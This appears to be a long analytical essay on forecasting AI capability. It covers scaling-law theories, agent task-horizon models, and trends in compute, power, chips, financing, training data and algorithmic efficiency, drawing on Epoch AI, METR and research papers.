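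Researchers have also tested these curves only over a short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed training almost perfectly, so the fit was little help in judging whether a ceiling was near. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but varied more in programming and planning. The tests therefore support extrapolating over about one doubling, but according to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased this kind of compute more than tenfold, or over three doublings, between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

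Developers can also spend more compute when the model answers. The simplest way is to let it try a problem k times and count a success if any attempt is right. Krajewski and colleagues found that, for a given model, the success rate Q on programming problems follows:

−ln Q = a / k^b

If ten attempts raise the success rate from 30% to 55%, this formula predicts 74% for 100 attempts. If every problem were equally hard and every attempt independent, ten attempts would already raise the rate to 97%. A likely reason for the slower gain is that the model cannot solve some problems however often it tries. More training compute makes the exponent b larger, so training compute and repeated attempts reinforce each other. On larger models and more attempts than the formula was fitted to, its average relative error was about 8%.

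These gains are useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt, as software tests can for a program. The formula also does not describe a single long chain of thought, on which reasoning models spend most of their extra compute.

### Why power laws appear

A well-tested theory of scaling could justify extrapolating beyond the range of the experiments, as the physics of heat did for clock speeds. AI researchers do not have one yet. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists at least three competing explanations for how loss falls with model size and data.

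One theory explains power laws by the geometry of the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, and that a model approximates this surface more finely as it gets more parameters or examples. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many points, or four times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If the error depends on that distance, the loss falls as a power of the number of points, and more slowly when d is large. Bahri and colleagues found the predicted patterns in simplified models and in standard networks. The theory is harder to test on language models because the dimension of a body of text is hard to measure independently.

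*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from separate skills, some of which are needed more often than others to predict the data. It assumes that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that a model learns the most common skills first. Once the model has learned n skills, the frequencies of the rest add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to the size of the model, the loss follows a power law in size. With α = 0.5, a model has to learn four times as many skills to halve the total frequency of those it hasn't learned. The theory also explains how an individual ability can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

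Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, where they had chosen the skills. In language models, they found only tentative signs that skill frequencies follow the required pattern. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The two theories may be compatible, since *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives versions of both as special cases of one model.

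Both theories attribute the power law in a model's loss to the structure of the data, but the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains none. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small language models on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points, which has no power law in its structure. The loss still followed a power law in both model size and data, and an exponential curve fitted several times worse. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence for a theory that assumes one in the data, and the theory has to predict the exponent as well.

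Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do predict it for the case where only data is scarce. They measured two properties of a body of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^−β. The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more preceding text. After n tokens of context, the remaining gain from longer context shrinks as n^−γ.

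With P tokens of training data, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance n at which n^−β falls to that level. This distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Substituting it into the second relation gives a loss that approaches its floor as P^(−γ/(2β)). The prediction has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the loss of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

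This is the strongest test any of these theories has passed, but it covers only two small text datasets and the case where model size and compute are not limiting. It also gives a reason to expect different exponents for different data. Developers now train on much more than ordinary text, including problems made for reinforcement learning, and none of these theories predicts exponents for the additional data.

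### From steps to task length

The last link has to explain why time horizons grow exponentially. In the simplest model, a task is a chain of n steps, the agent fails each step with the same probability p, and any failure ruins the task:

chance of success = (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a constant probability p of failing at each step, its 50% horizon is about 0.69/p steps, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. For example, raising the success rate on single steps from 99% to 99.5% hardly shows on a benchmark, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2025 that a constant failure rate fits METR's data reasonably well.

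METR's repeated attempts show that this cannot be literally true of each task. If GPT-5 failed at random on tasks of the length it completes half the time, it would succeed on all six attempts at only one task in 64, and fail on all six at another one in 64. Instead, each happens on about a third of the tasks. It makes more sense to read p as the share of steps that need a skill the agent lacks. A longer task is then more likely to contain at least one such step, and the agent will fail there however often it tries.

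Read this way, the model fits the theory of skills, in which the share of steps that need an unlearned skill falls as a power law in the number of skills learned. If that number grows exponentially because developers keep multiplying compute and data, the failure rate falls exponentially and the horizon grows exponentially. If compute and data grew more slowly, so would the horizon, as a causal correction for compute assumes.

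*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) uses a more flexible version to address three puzzles in METR's data. The first is that the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at the same pace, although one might expect reliable performance to improve more slowly. The second is that groups of models do better or worse than METR's fitted curve predicts on the same tasks. The third is that groups of tasks are easier or harder than the curve predicts for the same models.

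Ududec lets the chance of failure vary from step to step. He defines the *surprisal* of a step as −ln of the chance that the agent does it well enough, given that it has done the earlier ones well enough. The chance of completing the task is e raised to minus the sum of the surprisals. He assumes that this sum grows roughly as a power of the number of steps, n^κ. Some algebra then gives:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = 0.32^(1/κ)

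If κ is the same for every model, the ratio between the two horizons is constant and both grow at the same rate, which would resolve the first puzzle. If the failure rate is constant, κ is 1, and a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about five hours. The published 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours, which corresponds to a κ of 0.8. This could mean that later steps carry somewhat less risk than earlier ones, or that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

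The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon may not be constant outside METR's tasks. The horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's internal research tasks imply that it fell from about a quarter in March 2026 to about an eighth in October. If that estimate is roughly right, κ fell too, and we could infer little about the 80% horizon from a forecast of the 50% one.

When Ududec fitted his model to METR's data, the second puzzle disappeared but the third remained, so the model is still missing something about the tasks. He also leaves open what counts as a step in an actual task, so researchers cannot yet check the explanation directly by counting an agent's failures per step.

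Multiplying the links gives a poor forecast. Suppose the failure rate per step fell in proportion to the pretraining loss above its floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute would then make the horizon 1.5 times as long, compared with the 2.8 times that Whitfill and colleagues found. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, the horizon would double about every 19 months, whereas METR measured a doubling time of seven months.

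The failure rate would have to fall as roughly the 2.5th power of that part of the loss to match Whitfill and colleagues' figure, and none of the theories explains why it should. Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula predicted benchmark results better than the two-step method because it had fewer steps where errors could build up. For the same reason, a forecaster adjusting a time horizon for compute should use a direct estimate of compute's effect on the horizon, even a rough one, instead of deriving that effect from the loss.

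## Forecasting the supply of compute and data

A forecaster who knows how strongly compute affects capability still has to predict how much compute there will be. Compute and data are the two drivers that outsiders can measure. Chip designers report their sales, satellites photograph data centres under construction, and researchers can estimate how much text the web contains. Very large data centres take about two years to build, so outsiders can already see construction under way on much of the capacity due by early 2028.

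### From spending to training runs

The amount of new computing power equals spending multiplied by operations per dollar, so its growth depends on growth in both. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do much of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts more than $210 billion in capital expenditure by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that such spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection.

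Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by an average of about 49% a year since 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled every 2.5 years, or grown 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Some of the past gain came from calculating with less precise numbers. Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four, which leaves little room for further gains, so 32% is probably the safer rate for forecasts beyond the next generation of chips.

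Capital spending by the largest buyers grew about 70% a year up to 2025. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the yearly growth factor since 2024 for the computing power of AI chips sold. In 2023 that growth was about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Extending the 2023 rate to 2025 would have overestimated that year's new compute by a factor of almost six.

The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a rising share of it. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip usually used as the unit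 of compute.

The leading AI labs' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's total for long. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and both growth rates continue, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Their growth has to slow towards the industry's rate before then, even if every supplier meets its targets. A forecaster can predict this slowdown, but its date depends on growth rates measured over only two years.

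Each developer also divides its compute between final training runs, experiments and serving users. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI reports another $1.8 billion for serving users. The 2025 figures are a projected $9 billion for research and development out of a reported total of $16 billion, which leaves about $7 billion for serving. On these rough numbers, spending on serving nearly quadrupled, while spending on research and development rose by about 80%.

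| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.84× | third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | 2023 to 2025 |
| OpenAI's research compute, in dollars | 1.8× | 2024 to 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute for serving users, in dollars | about 4× | 2024 to 2025 |
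| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |

### Why training compute is harder to predict

OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop with round numbers. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. A model might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, a model could reach the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

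The techniques also made post-training a better use of additional money than pretraining. Tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, but it cost an extra $4 million instead of $400 million. Because rivals were ahead in programming, OpenAI didn't have time for the extra experiments this would have required on a model of GPT-4.5's size, so it chose a smaller one.

A forecaster who predicted OpenAI's total compute exactly, but assumed that the largest run would take a constant share of it, could therefore have been wrong about whether training compute would rise or fall. Lowering the capability forecast to match the smaller run would have been a second mistake, because GPT-5 was the better model on many useful tasks.

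The share of a developer's compute that goes to final training runs is hard to predict because it is small. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, or about 7% of its total compute. At two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of research and development compute. A developer that starts from 7% and gets no new chips could in principle still make its final runs ten times as large by diverting most of its other compute to them. That increase equals 1.4 years of growth at the usual rate of fivefold a year. If its total compute instead quadrupled while the share fell from 7% to 1.75%, its final runs would not grow.

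Serving customers takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. On the other hand, post-training can't keep delivering gains with little compute once it takes up much of the budget, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 for that reason. Outsiders can hardly check this, because they have little data on closed models after early 2025. They also have to decide whether to count a large model's training compute toward a small model's when the large model writes training material for the small one.

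### Power, chips and construction

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's power consumption at tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak demand. AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If the trend continues, they could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025.

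American power generation has not grown in decades, and data-centre developers have had trouble connecting to the grid. But electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it, so developers can afford expensive workarounds. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at times of peak demand. Such cuts would be technically difficult, but the estimate suggests that the shortage is mostly one of connections and peak capacity.

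A single training run may reach a power limit before the country does. Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, and the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7. Developers would then have to spread a run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives two examples of runs already spread this way, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

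Memory and packaging limited chip production more than power did in 2025. A process called advanced packaging joins an AI chip's logic circuits to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Manufacturers could move logic capacity from other products to AI, but they had to build more memory and packaging capacity. Using the middle of each estimated range, the packaging capacity of TSMC, the leading packager, grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, so annual growth slowed from 2.6-fold to 1.9-fold.

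Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. But the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Supply can grow as fast as ever and still fall short of demand, so a shortage alone doesn't justify lowering a compute forecast. The forecaster needs evidence that output will grow more slowly than before.

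Construction gives better evidence of this kind because the sites are visible. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists one site with more than a gigawatt of computing equipment, the 1,037-megawatt New Carlisle campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site has 824. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven. These rates are consistent, since power grows 2.3-fold a year and computing power per watt grows about 1.4-fold, which together give 3.2-fold annual growth in computing power, close to the 3.3-fold growth implied by doubling every seven months.

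If the seven-month trend continues to January 2028, the largest site will be equivalent to about 5.2 million H100s. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. Companies may still announce a larger site, but they may also finish construction late. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. This is mild evidence that the largest sites will grow more slowly from late 2027. Total compute may still grow as fast, because companies can build more sites.

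### Finance and the lead-time argument

AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute can keep quadrupling each year only if the world's total does too. With operations per dollar growing 1.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

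Financial analysts, by contrast, expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a consensus forecast of $1.1 to $1.2 trillion for every year from 2027 to 2030. If spending stayed flat, new compute would grow only as fast as operations per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The forecast looks a little like the solar scenarios that repeatedly projected that growth would soon level off. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports that the four companies' spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 and $740 billion in October, and that Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

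Sources disagree about whether lenders will finance further growth. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion and a projection that data centres will need about $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied one buildout, Anthropic's, in detail and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's yearly revenue was below $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion programme, and investors have since lent nearly that much for it. On the debt for chips, they charged 5.75% for the largest part, which Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% for a smaller part that has no guarantee and is repaid last. This shows that a fast-growing company with strong suppliers behind it can borrow tens of billions, but it is weaker evidence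 that lenders would provide trillions.

The most explicit argument for a slowdown considers both finance and construction time. Epoch AI made this argument when OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute. It estimated how long developers must wait for compute at each level of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
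| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors are unsure of their returns, so Epoch AI expects them to build in stages and wait for revenue from one stage before paying for the next. As the stages get longer, growth slows. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. After accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved its estimate to around 2035.

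Most of that delay comes from the assumption that investors wait. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year per tenfold increase only once would delay the cluster by less than two years. The delay grows to five years because Epoch AI lets the waiting times accumulate. The one-year wait is also uncertain, since in the article's closing caveat Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase as the central value and calls four months plausible.

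The lead-time estimates have been fairly accurate. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, which is within the range in the table. But investors lent much of the money for Anthropic's programme before its revenue rose sharply in 2026, and five separate projects are building its data centres in parallel. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Growth of 2.2-fold would have meant about $35 billion. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. One of the longest lead times in the original article has also shrunk. Epoch AI then expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030 and now lists it for January 2028.

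A forecaster who applied the lead-time correction to 2026 would thus have done worse than one who extended the trend. But 2026 is an early test of the correction, because the predicted delays are longest when developers need new chip factories, and OpenAI projects that its spending will grow more slowly from about 2028. If growth does slow then, the cause will matter, because a shortage of financing could end sooner than a delay in building factories.

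### The stock of human text

Compute-optimal training increases model size and data in equal proportion, so data grows with the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, but the amount of text people write does not grow that fast.

In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that training sets would use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and encyclopaedias, probably before 2026. They revised this estimate in 2024 because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be as useful as curated collections. They started from about 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, kept between 10% and 40% of them after filtering, and allowed for a three- to fivefold gain from training on the same text repeatedly. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion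 tokens, within a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past trends continued, developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The width of that range has only a modest effect on when training sets would use up the stock. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets grow 2.2-fold a year from there, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in about early 2028, and a stock ten times as large would last only 2.9 years longer.

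The gain from repetition comes from an experiment. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and fitted a formula for the value of repeated text. If a developer has U tokens and repeats them r times after the first pass, they are worth as much as this amount of fresh text:

U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4)))

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text, since it is worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times as much.

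Even a real shortage of text would have slowed progress only gradually at first. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the largest Llama 3 model's loss is 0.075 above the minimum possible, with 0.044 due to limited model size and 0.031 due to limited data. With 100 times the compute and enough new text, this excess would fall to 0.033. If the text stayed at 15.6 trillion tokens and all the extra compute went into a larger model, the excess would fall to 0.040, the same as with 36 times the compute and enough text. Another hundredfold increase in compute without new text would achieve little, because the 0.031 due to limited data would remain however large the model became.

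At fivefold growth a year, this puts developers about eight months behind after three years and almost three years behind after six. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and models of that size would be very expensive to run. But it suggests that the forecast of a sudden stop was too strong, even for a forecaster who expected no substitute for human text.

### What developers used instead

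One substitute for human text is synthetic data, which is text written by models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models lose rare information, and eventually produce nonsense, if each generation learns mainly from the previous one's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this does not happen if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it.

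Training on synthetic rewordings of human text can be better than repeating the original. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared the two while preparing its 2025 model Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopaedia text answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered about 29%. Developers also became better at selecting human text, which forecasters usually count as a gain in efficiency.

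Tasks for reinforcement learning were the more important substitute. The developer supplies a problem and a way to check the answer, but nobody has to write out a solution. In January 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, presented R1-Zero, which it had trained this way without any human examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. For a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek used 85,000 tasks in 1,800 simulated environments.

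Developers can run short of these tasks too. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI says the growth of post-training is partly limited by how fast developers can build new environments. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic and think that data from a model's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of human data fairly smoothly.

The predicted shortage of text is a useful case for judging causal corrections because Villalobos and colleagues calculated it carefully and much of their calculation still looks right. The largest training set that Alibaba disclosed for its Qwen3 models in 2025 had 36 trillion tokens, close to what 2.2-fold growth from Llama 3 implies. A forecaster who in September 2024 expected the shortage to halve progress on the ECI would have predicted a gain of three points a year instead of the previous six. Reasoning models then gained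 14 points a year. After two years, the corrected forecast would have been 22 points too low, and a baseline that extrapolated the old pace would have been 16 points too low.

A forecaster would have been wrong to treat a limit on one kind of data as a limit on capability. Villalobos and colleagues listed synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient use of text as possible ways forward, but nobody outside the AI companies could estimate how much these would add, or when. Developers had mostly used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful and polite, and OpenAI kept its work on reasoning private until it released o1.

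Almost all of the error in the estimated effect on capability (S in the earlier formula for sizing a correction) came from the unknown substitutes rather than uncertainty about the stock of text. Measuring the stock more precisely would not have helped, and a forecaster who recognised this would have applied only a small part of the correction.

Substitution has also been uneven, because tasks for reinforcement learning are easiest to make in mathematics and programming. Good examples are still scarce for work that only people can judge, so correcting a forecast for limited data is easier to justify there than when forecasting the time horizon on software tasks.

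## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute an old and a new training method need to reach the same capability, and they attribute the difference to better methods. They use this indirect measure because outsiders cannot count better methods the way they count chips.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b with about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI used the trend among OpenAI's other models to estimate how much compute the higher score would once have required, and from this calculated an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

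### Solving for the remainder

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to the whole field. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind the ECI. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta built the models in each generation in the same way. The average k was 0.168.

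The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. With unchanged methods, that would have taken e^(0.55/0.168), or 26.4, times the compute each year. If training compute actually grew 4.5-fold a year, the remaining factor is 26.4/4.5, or 5.9. Ho and colleagues instead estimated b for each model and got nearly the same answer, about sixfold a year.

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20, which lowers the remainder in this example to 3.5. The Llama 3.1 models give 0.12, which raises it to 22. Each of these slopes comes from only four models.

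### What ends up in the remainder

Economists measure productivity as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimates of algorithmic efficiency are also residuals. They count anything that raises scores without adding to the recorded training compute as an improvement in algorithms.

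Better data probably accounts for a large part of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, calls the term "algorithmic progress" misleading for this reason. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports him with an experiment in which better data saved over three times as much compute as better model design. The experiment compared a 2019 dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to with a 2025 dataset taken from a far larger web crawl and filtered by a classifier that predicted which text would improve a model. Most of the newer datasets are selected from that same crawl, so this source of gains is finite. Filtering may also help large models less, because they need more text and can learn from mediocre text.

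Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, also inflates the remainder. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a 33-fold efficiency gain because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate, but including them only changed it from sixfold to fivefold. Distillation that developers have not disclosed could still affect the estimate.

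Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks for which leading companies had published results with their scores on other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about doubling the compute at the average slope, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A constant advantage would not affect the yearly rate, though a growing one would.

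On some tests, early reasoning models did as well as if they had used ten times the pretraining compute, but they also used much more compute to answer each question. Efficiency measures based on training compute leave out this extra compute, so they count the whole improvement as a gain in efficiency.

The method can also understate progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. The method measures gains only after a model first reaches the chosen level of performance, so it omits the earlier work that made that level possible. They thought this earlier work might well account for more progress than the 44-fold gain.

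### Why the estimates disagree

Forecasters have most often used the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. In February 2026 Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gave a best guess of tenfold annual progress for all stages of training.

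| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Fit to models of 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, slope from Llama models | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues | Same scores, one regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models of 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |
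| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× (if a key exponent gap is 25% off) |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Experiments on small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard error) |
| Epoch AI | Judgment from the literature, February 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Some of these differences are real. A study of pretraining up to 2023 leaves out reasoning models, and progress may have sped up since then. MIRI's figure measures how quickly a follower can match a level others have already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one. Ho and colleagues also found faster progress, about ninefold a year, when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

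Estimating progress from the most efficient models also picks up errors, because a model looks like a breakthrough if its compute is underestimated. Short gaps between models make this worse when gains are converted to annual rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for 12 months, efficiency would improve 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

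Other differences come only from the statistical method. Using the same scores, Ho and colleagues estimated gains of 2.7-fold a year when they took the effect of compute from all models together, 6-fold when they took it from the Llama families, and 20-fold when they fitted compute and date in one regression. Pooling all models exaggerates the effect of compute, because later models had both more compute and better methods. Fitting compute and date together is subject to the identification problem.

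Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months. One measures pretraining, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one comes from the falling price of running models. If these kinds of progress had different causes, the estimates would be similar only by coincidence.

Cunningham and colleagues still used threefold in their own calculations in September 2026, although they listed the tenfold guess beside it.

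### Gains that grow with scale

Ho's 2024 paper estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the methods themselves to find out which inventions had produced that gain.

They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

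| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original schedule | under 1.05× |

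Replacing one component at a time can exaggerate what each invention contributed, because an old component may work badly in a new design even if it worked well in the old one. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the individual results implied a 3.55-fold loss.

They also compared their Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer with all its newer components. Adding published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76-fold. This was less than a hundredth of the gain they were trying to explain.

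Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. If C is training compute, the loss above its floor was:

- Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Setting the two power laws equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The newer components together barely changed the Transformer's exponent.

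When extrapolated to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between model size and data as the Chinchilla law recommends reduces it by another factor of 3.7. Both savings grow with scale. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, or 81% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The first two changes account for the 88% share of scale-dependent gains mentioned earlier. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute efficiency gains largely to many small improvements.

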